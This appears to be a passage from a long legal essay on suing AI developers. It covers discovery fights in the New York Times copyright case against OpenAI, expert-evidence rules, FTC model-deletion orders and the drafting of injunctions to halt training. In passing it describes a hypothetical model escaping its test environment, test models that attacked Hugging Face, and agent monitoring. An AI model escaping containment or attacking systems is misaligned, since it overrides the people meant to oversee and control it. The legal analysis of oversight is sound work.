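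On May 13, 2025, she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this violated the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. Stein left the order in place on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

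The duty to save new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved the following month, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The order covered new conversations for about four and a half months, and it came almost 16 months after the newspaper's first letter.

### A sample of 20 million conversations

In July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted that number as a first step. In the autumn OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the company also offered summary data on how people used ChatGPT. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

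Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he reasoned that the sample was limited to 20 million logs, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order already restricted who could use the data.

The privacy objection had some merit, since most of these users had never asked ChatGPT about a newspaper. In a letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called it a pretext. A relevance search would have exposed fewer people, but OpenAI would have chosen what the publishers saw. The publishers also could not have calculated how often ChatGPT repeated articles, because they would have needed the conversations in which it did not repeat one as well as those in which it did.

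OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, with 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. At a hearing a month later, Wang called the sample "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026.

In a brief of October 23, 2026, described in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 1.2 per million. The publishers object to the sample itself. They say OpenAI had deleted more than a million of the conversations chosen for it and substituted others, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. These come to at least 1.73 million, or nearly 9 per cent of the sample. (The publishers' motion rounds this up to 10 per cent.)

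At the rate OpenAI reports, the missing conversations would have contained about two verbatim copies. If they were ten times as likely as the others to contain one, they would have held about 21, nearly doubling the total. Stein's inference about why people delete conversations makes a higher rate plausible, but nobody can measure it now. Even a doubled overall rate would be only about 2 per million conversations, though that is still about 2,000 copies per billion.

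### Questioning the company

A plaintiff can require a company to designate a witness to testify on its behalf, and the company must prepare that witness. OpenAI designated Vincent Monaco, an employee who gave the court five sworn declarations during the case. The publishers questioned him on January 27 and 28, 2026. Wang found that the pattern of objections and Monaco's resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the examination, and ordered OpenAI to produce him again.

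According to the News Plaintiffs, Monaco acknowledged at the second deposition, on April 8, that OpenAI could search its conversation logs. It had already assembled two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, with identifying details removed. They belonged to Project Giraffe, an internal effort to test how far its models reproduced copyrighted text. In a May 2025 declaration, Monaco had said that OpenAI would need to design a custom system to search a large set of logs for specific content. Much of his testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders cannot judge how badly it contradicts his declarations.

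In March, Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In May, the company said the set of 78 million had been available on the inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the publishers had been asking for data they could already reach but did not recognise. Access to a developer's files may be of little use without someone from the company to explain what they are.

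### The request for sanctions

On July 9, 2026, the Times and 16 other media organisations, by The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) count, asked the court to punish OpenAI. They want the court to bar the company from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. They also want it to forbid OpenAI to dispute that finding, instruct the jury accordingly, and award them costs.

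Two parts of Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are most important here. Rule 37(b) applies when a party disobeys a discovery order. The judge may then treat disputed facts as proven, exclude evidence or, in extreme cases, decide the whole case against that party. Rule 37(e) deals with lost electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. The penalty then depends on the consequences and the motive:

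- If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm.
- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or end the case.

The publishers allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations into an unsearchable form, deleted billions more, and kept deleting after the May 2025 order. OpenAI replied in August, denying that it had violated the order or misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). It accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The court does not seem to have ruled on the sanctions motion by early December.

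The publishers have a good argument if the hidden testimony is as they describe it, because OpenAI would then have opposed preservation partly by denying an ability it had. They will find it harder to prove intent for the deletions themselves, since OpenAI can say it was honouring its users' choices. The court could settle the matter between the parties by finding that the copying was systematic, but that finding would not establish how often ChatGPT copied anything. A judge in a safety case could similarly presume that missing test results were bad, but would not learn from that presumption what the model can do.

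### Cost, delay and secrecy

| Evidence obtained or secured | Date | Full months since the Times sued |
|---|---|---|
| Order for supervised inspection | September 2024 | 8 |
| Order to preserve conversations | May 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI's searches of its training data | About June 2025 | 17 |
| Usable sample of 20 million conversations | January 2026 | 24 |
| Second deposition | April 2026 | 27 |

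A developer could have completed several consecutive 90-day training runs in that time. The publishers could accept the delay because they were suing mainly over copying that had already happened, but someone trying to stop a run could not wait that long.

By July 2026 the dispute over evidence had taken at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* puts The New York Times's spending on litigation against AI companies at more than $28 million, including a separate case against Perplexity. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence. A private citizen like Hunt could not pay for a dispute on this scale, and most nonprofits would struggle to.

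The public has seen only part of the evidence produced in discovery. Federal judges can order that trade secrets not be disclosed, or that only certain people see them. In this case the publishers' lawyers and experts work under a protective order, and the parties file full briefs under seal and redacted versions in public. These protections make it easier for a judge to order disclosure, because the company risks less. But another plaintiff or a regulator who wanted the same evidence would normally have to ask the court to change the order, or start gathering the evidence from scratch.

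### Standing before discovery

The publishers got their evidence only because their main claims survived OpenAI's motions to dismiss. A plaintiff in federal court must allege an injury before discovery begins. This requirement can block a plaintiff whose injury depends on what happened inside the company, because the plaintiff may need discovery to describe the injury.

The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet met this problem after suing OpenAI in February 2024. They alleged that the company had removed authors' names and other copyright information from their articles before training on them, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits in some circumstances. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case that November. According to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI*, she found that they had alleged no "actual adverse effects" from the removal. She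 also saw no substantial risk that ChatGPT would repeat their articles word for word, because the training data were so vast.

That second point was an estimate of how a model behaves, and the logs that could have tested it belonged to the defendant. OpenAI's later count of 24 verbatim outputs suggests that McMahon was right about ordinary use. But she had to decide without that count, and a judge with equally little information could be wrong about another model.

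In April 2026, defence lawyers Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold recommended challenging standing in a related kind of case, partly because a successful challenge ends the suit "before costly and intrusive technical discovery begins". Their article, *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, cited McMahon's decision as an early signal of how courts would rule.

On December 4, 2026, just over two years after the case was dismissed, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, vacated the dismissal and sent the case back. *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court voted 2–1 and held that the publishers had plausibly alleged a real injury. The majority agreed with the publishers' theory that removing the information is a traditional copyright injury, according to *2nd Circ. Reopens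 Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026). On that reasoning, the publishers do not have to show at the outset that ChatGPT has repeated their articles, but they still have to prove that OpenAI removed the information and broke the law by doing so.

The ruling solves the problem for news sites by treating the hidden act as the injury. That is of little help to a plaintiff who fears a dangerous model, because no court has recognised the training of such a model as an injury in itself. Other ways around the problem are only partial:

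- In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), the Second Circuit allowed plaintiffs to allege facts "upon information and belief" when the defendant alone has the details. The allegation still has to be plausible, so the plaintiff needs some outside evidence, such as an incident report or a former employee's account.
- A federal judge can permit limited discovery on standing alone, but doesn't have to. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* faced a suggestion that the government might privately tell the judge whom it was watching. The Supreme Court rejected the idea, because the plaintiffs had the burden of proving standing.
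- Some states allow discovery before a suit. A Texas court can order a deposition to investigate a possible claim if the likely benefit outweighs the burden. An opponent of a training run in Texas might use this, although the developer would object that the request was a fishing expedition.

Requiring companies to answer every accusation with internal records would also be a mistake. Discovery is expensive even for an innocent defendant, and competitors could use it to learn trade secrets. A judge can reduce the conflict by first ordering limited discovery, such as a single test report, and deciding on standing after reading it.

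### Proving where training took place

Even a plaintiff who gets past this stage may find that the necessary evidence doesn't exist. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London in January 2023 over the training of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. UK copyright law covers only copying in the United Kingdom, so Getty had to show that some of the training happened there. Stability said all of it had happened abroad and asked for an early ruling. In December 2023 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused, because some evidence suggested otherwise and disclosure (the English equivalent of discovery) might clarify where the training took place.

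Getty dropped the training claim near the end of the trial in June 2025 because, even after disclosure, it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. The judgment in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* on November 4, 2025 therefore did not decide whether the training was lawful. Smith rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, that the model itself was an infringing copy, because the model does not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over watermarks in some of the generated images.

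The result may simply mean that Stability told the truth about where it trained its model. Even so, it shows that a claim can fail because of where training took place, before a court considers what the developer did.

Courts elsewhere have given less weight to the servers' location. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court held in an interim order that Indian copyright law applied to OpenAI's training abroad, because someone had accessed the news agency ANI's material from within India. OpenAI appealed in November, according to Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India's Copyright Law* (2026). Ontario's Court of Appeal, also in a preliminary ruling, let Canadian news organisations proceed against OpenAI because they had a "good arguable case" that the alleged infringement was sufficiently connected to the province, as Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) explains.

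### Records in a safety case

A safety plaintiff would have less use for the training data. Searching it for phrases might show whether the developer had removed material on making pathogens, but it can't show how a model will behave. Test results, incident logs and internal risk assessments would be more useful because they could show what the developer knew about this particular model. Executives' public statements about AI in general do not show that.

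Such records might be easier to obtain than millions of conversations because there are fewer of them and most test results contain nothing about customers. Federal judges can also order discovery early when a plaintiff needs it for a preliminary injunction. Requesting the last three risk assessments of a named model, rather than everything about its safety, could shorten the process from years to weeks.

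Secrecy would be a larger problem, because a detailed report on how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack could be dangerous. A supervised room like the one in San Francisco would work better for reading such a report than it did for the publishers' experts, who had to run long searches. If the report contained classified information, the government could try to keep it out of the case altogether.

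Developers may also claim legal privilege. Communications with lawyers to obtain legal advice are normally exempt from discovery, as is much of the material that a party prepares for litigation. OpenAI's list of privileged documents includes one that the publishers link to the search tools, described as "prepared at the direction of" OpenAI's outside lawyers. The publishers also asked for later evaluations of copying, or at least a list of them. Wang denied the request but left them free to renew it. A developer that had its lawyers commission its frankest risk assessments could try to claim privilege over them. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so a plaintiff who knew enough to ask could still question an engineer about what the model had done.

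Some of the evidence may never have existed. Incident logs record only what monitoring detected, and discovery does not require a company to write a risk assessment it never made. However, the federal rules let a party ask to "test, or sample" the other side's electronic information as well as read it, so a plaintiff's expert could try to examine the model directly on the developer's machines. That would be possible only if the developer had kept the right version of the weights, including any intermediate versions in dispute. A plaintiff should therefore ask on the first day for an order to preserve them.

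### Screening expert predictions

Test results do not explain themselves to a judge, so both sides would call experts. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the conditions. The party offering a qualified expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
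4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether others can test an expert's method, whether it has gone through peer review, what its error rate is, what standards control it, and whether the field accepts it. The list is flexible, and a new method can pass without satisfying every item.

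*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is probably more relevant to AI risk. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of their testimony. It said a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. Even sound studies might not support a conclusion about a man with much smaller exposure.

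Suppose an expert finds that a model left its test environment in 3 of 1,000 trials (invented numbers) and bases a prediction on that result.

| Step in the testimony | Basis | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The current model escapes in about 0.3 per cent of trials | Repeated tests | Admit |
| Its successor will be more capable | Published trends | Probably admit |
| The successor will escape more often in ordinary use | Extrapolation from tests | Disputed |
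| It has a 10 per cent chance of killing thousands of people | Personal judgement | Exclude, or give little weight |

The first step has a known error rate. If the trials are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.06 to 0.9 per cent. The third step resembles the problem in *Joiner*, because testers often remove safeguards or push a model towards misbehaviour, while ordinary users may give it more time and better tools. The expert would need evidence that such tests have predicted behaviour in use. No comparable cases support the last step, and a survey of other experts would show only that they share the opinion.

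Rule 702 applies to developers' experts too. An expert who testifies that the next model will be safe needs a reliable method for predicting that, and may not have one. But this does not help the plaintiff much, because if the judge excludes both sides' predictions, the party with the burden of proof normally loses, and that is usually the plaintiff.

The rule is less strict at the preliminary injunction stage, which matters most for a training run, because judges may rely on less formal evidence there. Judges who sit without a jury also often hear doubtful testimony and then decide how much weight to give it. State courts have their own tests. Florida adopted the *Daubert* approach in 2019, and in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) the California Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude speculative expert opinions.

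Each side will also want to know how the other obtained its results. The Times's complaint included an exhibit of ChatGPT outputs that copied its articles, and OpenAI says the newspaper manipulated the prompts to get them. In March 2026 OpenAI asked to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit and to see the prompts and outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). A developer would make the same demand of anyone who claimed to have made its model behave dangerously. The demand is fair, since it matters whether the behaviour appears after one prompt in a million or every day.

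### Experts who work for the court

Under Rule 706, a federal judge can appoint an expert whom neither side has hired. The expert reports findings to both parties, who can question the expert under oath. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in shares the judge sets.

The best-known example is the panel of four scientists that Judge Sam Pointer appointed in 1996, during the litigation over silicone breast implants, to examine whether implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. They reported in 1998 that the existing research did not support the link. Their report gave judges across the country a common account of the science, but it took about two years and relied on already published studies. A panel on a new model would have few published studies to review and would probably have to run its own tests.

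Neutral members would also be hard to find. Many people who understand frontier models work for a developer, own shares in one or have publicly campaigned for regulation. Johnson made a similar point about physicists and the collider. A judge could appoint people from both camps, or choose specialists in security testing who have no stake in AI.

A narrower assignment might be more useful. In September 2024, Wang had to rely on OpenAI's lawyers to say whether the company could search its own data. An independent engineer with a week's access to its systems might have answered that question and possibly prevented much of the dispute that followed. In a safety case, a court's expert could check similarly limited facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether its monitoring covers every agent, or whether it has kept the weights that the plaintiff wants to examine. This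 would not require the expert to predict a catastrophe or the developer to show its secrets to an opponent.

### Reports from outside evaluators

Independent groups such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute already test models before or after release. Their reports are useful in court because they predate the lawsuit and nobody designed their methods to win it.

A report that a plaintiff offers to prove its findings is hearsay, however, so it needs a route into evidence:

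- The evaluator can testify in person, if the testimony meets Rule 702.
- Another expert can rely on the report if experts in the field reasonably use such material, though the report itself may stay out of evidence.
- A developer that publishes the report and endorses its findings may have adopted them, in which case the plaintiff can use them like the developer's own statements.
- Findings from a government body's legally authorised investigation have an exception of their own. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court applied it to the opinions as well as the facts in a Navy report on a plane crash. It is less clear that testing under a voluntary agreement with a developer counts as such an investigation.

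Evaluators may not want to testify, and a judge can protect an expert whom neither side has hired from having to give opinions based on independent research. That protection does not cover a study that one of the parties requested, so an evaluator who tested a model at the developer's invitation is easier to subpoena than one who tested only the public version. A confidentiality agreement with the developer does not by itself block a subpoena, although a judge may limit who sees the testimony.

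A report's weight as evidence depends on how much access the evaluators had. METR and Redwood Research, for example, had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring, so their review is better evidence about the system at that time than about the current one. An evaluator who had only a few days with a model can show that it did something dangerous, but not that it never would. Evaluations that find a problem will therefore usually help a plaintiff more than clean ones help a developer.

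A study's funding can also discredit it. In October 2026 the court granted OpenAI's motion over a study that the publishers had cited without disclosing that their lawyers had funded it, and the publishers withdrew it, according to OpenAI. A plaintiff could raise a similar objection to an evaluation that a developer had paid for, and would want to see the contract, the drafts and any changes the developer requested. If evaluators come to expect such demands, some developers may give them less access, which would leave later plaintiffs with less evidence.

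## The FTC's deletion orders: what a court can do once a model exists

After a training run has finished, a court may still be able to make the developer delete the model, limit its use or keep it from the public. The clearest examples of deletion come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which between 2021 and 2023 settled with three companies on terms that included destroying models. As in the copyright cases, the FTC was concerned with how the companies had handled data. It did not claim that any of the models could escape control or help someone build a weapon.

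### Three settlements

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it used millions of faces from customers' photos to develop facial recognition, which it also sold to businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo collected data from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition on shoppers, and the FTC said it did so without testing the technology's accuracy or protecting shoppers from foreseeable harm.

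| | Everalbum, 2021 | WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Rite Aid, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company had to delete | Photos from closed accounts, facial data used without consent, and models built with users' photos | Children's data held without parental consent, and models built with children's data | Shoppers' photos and videos, and models derived from them |
| Main deadlines | 30 days for the photos, 90 days for the models | 30 days to obtain consent or delete the data | 45 days for the photos, 60 days to tell other recipients to delete theirs |
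| Who issued the order | The FTC itself | A federal court | A federal court, with the bankruptcy court's approval also needed |

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* sets the deadlines for Everalbum and defines the models to be destroyed as those developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric information. The Kurbo order uses similar words. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, the company would have to delete a whole model even if it had obtained most of the training data lawfully. But the order may not have led to the deletion of any model. The FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained one, and nobody had identified one that the order would cover, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

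In 2019, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought the later Everalbum settlement, which imposed a similar remedy, was the first FTC settlement to require the deletion of work derived from data as well as the data itself.

All three companies agreed to their orders. Everalbum gave up its right to judicial review, and in Kurbo's case the court approved the settlement 15 days after the parties filed it. No judge had to decide whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to destroy a valuable model, so the settlements are weak precedents for a contested case.

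Everalbum and Kurbo confirmed the deletion by sworn statement. The FTC also promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. In the redacted public version, Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, covered the deletion in one sentence, stating that it had submitted its sworn statements on time. That sentence doesn't show how many models the company destroyed or how it found every copy. Paravision stayed in business after losing its old models, and wrote that it had trained the technology it was then selling on other images and that this technology ranked among the best in the world.

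### A less willing FTC

The FTC has since become more reluctant to ask for deletion. In March 2026 it settled with OkCupid, a dating site that in 2014 had given users' photos and demographic data to Clarifai, an AI company, to train facial recognition. The settlement required no deletion, and neither did the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy. Commissioner Mark Meador has said that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

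Clarifai deleted the material anyway. The FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing, but some Democrats in Congress had criticised the settlement as too weak. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted 3 million photos, and later told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not tell Reuters how many models there were or how long it had used them. OkCupid had handed over the photos about 12 years before the deletion.

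For the reasons given in *Heckler*, an outsider can't make the FTC seek deletion, but can ask a judge to order it. US copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them. In its 2023 complaint, The New York Times asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its work, and USA Today also asked for models to be destroyed in its October 2026 complaint. These requests depend partly on whether a model counts as a copy of its training data, the point on which Getty lost in London.

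### Why the end of training need not end the case

In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Internal Revenue Service obtained tapes of conversations between the Church and its lawyers while the Church was still appealing against their release. The government argued that this made the appeal moot. The Supreme Court held that it did not, because a court could still order officials to return or destroy their copies. That remedy was only partial, since no court could make officials forget what they had heard, but it was enough for the appeal to continue.

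A court can treat a finished model in much the same way. It cannot undo the training, but if it can still order the model deleted, limit its use or ban its release, the developer should not be able to end the case by finishing the run. The resident in the earlier example of a 100-day run should therefore ask for all three remedies in the complaint, as well as a halt.

The remedy still has to fit the injury. Deleting Grok would not help a neighbour in Southaven who breathed the turbines' exhaust while xAI trained the model. Deletion could help an author whose books are in the training data or a person whom the model itself endangers, though the endangered person would still have to show that the danger was imminent.

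A judge is unlikely to order deletion before the final judgment, because nobody could reverse it if the plaintiff lost, and the weights may be important evidence. An interim order could instead require the developer to take the model out of use and keep a sealed copy offline. The Everalbum order addressed a similar conflict between deletion and preserving evidence by letting the company keep anything it needed for pending litigation. The company had to describe that material in a sworn statement and delete it within 30 days after the duty to keep it ended.

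### Weights held by one company

A court has the most control while one developer holds every copy. It could ban public release but allow research, or allow the model to answer questions but not to act on the internet. A deletion order has to cover backups and the intermediate copies saved during training. Finding them all may be difficult, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

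Deletion also leaves the developer with its chips, its code and what its engineers have learned. If the original run took 90 days, the developer could have a similar model about 90 days later. That is acceptable when the complaint is about data, because the developer can retrain without the disputed material. If the complaint is that the model is too dangerous to exist, the order also has to prohibit retraining, so the plaintiff must again ask the court to stop training.

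### Weights copied into later models

By the time a court rules, the developer may have used the first model to build others. Suppose a judge orders a company with four models to delete every model developed "in whole or in part" with certain data.

| Model | How the company made it | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trained on the disputed data | Yes |
| B | Further training of A's weights | Almost certainly |
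| C | New weights, trained partly on text that A produced | Arguable |
| D | New weights, but engineers used A to write some of the training code | Probably not, though the wording leaves room for argument |

A judge who read the words broadly enough to include D might make the company delete nearly everything it had built since A, even though deleting D would remove little or none of the disputed data. A reading that covered only A would let the company escape by training A for one more day and renaming it. A better order would require a record of which models descend from which, and then list the ones the company must delete. The judge could also let the company keep C if tests showed that C did not reproduce the disputed material.

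Other companies may hold some of the models derived from the original, since the company that adapts a model to a new purpose need not be the one that first trained it (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, 2024). A federal injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents and employees, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in active concert or participation" with them. It usually doesn't bind a customer that bought a copy a year ago and adapted it for its own business. The plaintiff can sue the customer too, or ask the judge to make the developer use any contractual right it has to recall the copy. Rite Aid had to tell other recipients to delete the photos and anything they had built from them, but that instruction did not have the force of a court order.

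### Weights published for anyone to download

A court cannot recover weights that others have downloaded, but it can order the developer to remove its own copy, stop issuing updates and keep the weights of its next model private.

Judges may react as a California appeals court did in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). The DVD industry's licensing body had sued Andrew Bunner and others for revealing a trade secret by posting a program online that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The court refused to uphold a preliminary injunction, largely because so many people had already copied the program that there was no secret left to protect. A developer could similarly argue that an order to take down published weights would achieve nothing.

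For large models that argument is overstated. As Lee and colleagues observe, only experts with substantial computing resources can use a model on its own, so most people reach it through a service that someone else runs. If the plaintiff also sued the main hosting companies, an order might greatly reduce ordinary use. It would do much less against a criminal group or a foreign government with its own chips. Relief after publication is therefore more useful to an author who wants to stop commercial copying than to someone who fears a deliberate attack.

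### Writing an order to stop training

Federal rules, like Florida's, require reasonable detail in an injunction. An order that "the defendant must not train a new model" would probably fail in practice, even though it is clear.

The hardest word to define is "new." Florida's "any AI model" is too broad, and the California nonprofits' "more capable" is too uncertain, so a judge might prefer a limit on computation, such as 10²⁶ operations per run. A developer could then train a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and train it further with another 0.5 × 10²⁶. Neither run would exceed the limit, but the finished model would have used 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The order should therefore limit the total computation used to produce a set of weights, including any used to create the model that training started from.

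Further training also includes repairs. Perez recounts that Anthropic regained permission to offer Claude Fable 5 worldwide after it trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block a known way around the model's safeguards. A ban on all training would have prohibited that work. An order could allow training solely to fix a safety fault if the developer notifies the court or a monitor beforehand. However, developers would be tempted to describe other improvements as fixes.

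An order needs a separate clause on internal use, because a ban on public release would not cover models still in testing, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

The order must also continue to apply after the company is sold or reorganised. The Everalbum order bound the company's successors and assigns and required notice within 14 days of any merger, sale or new subsidiary that might affect compliance. An AI order would also need to name foreign subsidiaries. A cloud company that knew of the order and still rented the developer chips for a forbidden run could be acting in concert with the developer. Plaintiffs would do better to notify the main suppliers of the order than to argue about this later.

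Finally, the developer needs to know when it may start again. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found only seven with binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume. A judge could not borrow a complete set of terms from any of them and would have to write these conditions into the order.

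Even a well-written order fails if the company is unable to obey it. Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody had stopped the system. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, but mostly technical for agents. Classifying incident reports by machine is a rough method, and telling the two causes apart must often require judgement. But if the finding is broadly right, a court should order a company that runs agents to maintain a working means of stopping them, and should also specify when the company must use it.

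### Checking that the company has obeyed

A sworn statement is the cheapest check on deletion, and anyone who knowingly signs a false one risks prosecution for perjury. It works best when many employees know the truth, because one of them might report a lie. It does not reveal an honest mistake, such as a forgotten backup.

The Everalbum order also let FTC staff check compliance by requiring the company to produce records within ten days, interviewing employees who agreed to it and posing as customers. A private plaintiff has no such staff, but a federal judge can appoint a special master, an outsider who supervises compliance on the court's behalf, usually at the parties' expense.

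Computing records could show whether a large run had taken place. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second:

- A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million chip-hours, or all the chips for 29 days. That is about 8 per cent of the company's yearly capacity.
- Further training with 10²³ operations needs about 69,000 chip-hours, or all the chips for 42 minutes.

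An auditor who compared the company's electricity bills and scheduling records with its known work would have a good chance of noticing a large hidden training run. A small run would be lost among ordinary variations, even though a little further training can change a model's behaviour considerably. The auditor would also have to check that a job labelled "customer service" was not actually training, and count any chips the company rented elsewhere. These records can therefore support a ban on large runs much better than a ban on all further training.

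### Contempt, and obeying an order's spirit

A judge can hold a company in contempt of court for disobeying an injunction. In civil contempt, the judge usually imposes a fine that grows until the company complies, or orders it to compensate the other side.

Cases are difficult when a developer follows the wording of an order but defeats its purpose. For example, a developer could obey a ban on training but still make its existing model far more capable by giving it better tools and more computing time for each answer. In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949), a company under an order to obey federal wage law had adopted new pay schemes that violated that law. The Supreme Court held that the company could not escape contempt just because the order had not mentioned those schemes, and observed that it could have asked the trial judge to clarify the order. But in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019),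 which concerned creditors who pursued a man after his bankruptcy, the Court held that civil contempt is improper where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited the conduct.

In *Epic Games v. Apple*, for example, a federal judge ordered Apple in 2021 to let app developers direct customers to other ways to pay. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27 per cent on the resulting sales, which left developers with little reason to use them. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. Apple argued that a company can be punished only for breaking an order's terms, not its spirit.

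The AI developer's case would be harder for a judge. The conduct in *McComb* was already illegal under the wage law, but no statute prohibits giving a model more computing time, so the developer could plausibly claim a fair ground of doubt. A plaintiff worried about this should ask at the start for a clause on tools and computing time, and a developer who is unsure should ask the judge before acting.

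### The cost of a mistaken order

A temporary halt is expensive even if the judge later lifts it. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 30 days costs $144 million, not counting any loss of customers or staff. A judge should ask how much of that the developer could avoid by using the chips for other work.

The judge sets the amount of the plaintiff's bond, and the federal government does not have to post one. A wrongly restrained company can normally recover no more than the bond, because the Supreme Court stated in *W. R. Grace v. Rubber Workers* (1983) that a company has no claim for damages without one. Requiring the full $144 million would stop almost every private plaintiff, while a $10,000 bond would leave the developer with nearly the whole cost of a mistake. Federal courts in California and nearby states have often accepted small bonds, or none, from environmental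 groups. An AI safety group would ask for the same treatment, and would have a stronger argument for it if the order were narrow. Users who lose access to a model recover nothing from a bond of any size, because it protects only the parties.

In December 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated reviews, because customers could use it to write fake ones. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* quotes an earlier dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, who feared "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". The FTC could lift the ban, but it could not have restored deleted weights. This is a reason to seal a disputed model rather than delete it while an appeal is still possible, although a sealed copy can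 be stolen.

Users may also object that an order restricts their freedom of speech, since people use models to write and to find information. American courts have not settled whether a model's output is itself protected speech. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protests outside an abortion clinic, the Supreme Court held that an injunction restricting speech must burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. An order to remove a popular chatbot because of what it tells people would face that test or a stricter one.

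An order aimed at conduct would be easier to defend. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York closed a bookshop as a nuisance because prostitution took place there, and the Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem, although the closure also stopped the sale of books. A judge could reason the same way when suspending a model because it breaks into computers. A large number of users would not be decisive either. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that threatened to shut down an app with 170 million American users, because the government was concerned about a foreign adversary's access to their data and not about what they said. Still, people who already depend on a model have a stronger objection than people who might use one that has not been trained yet, so a plaintiff has one more reason to act before release.
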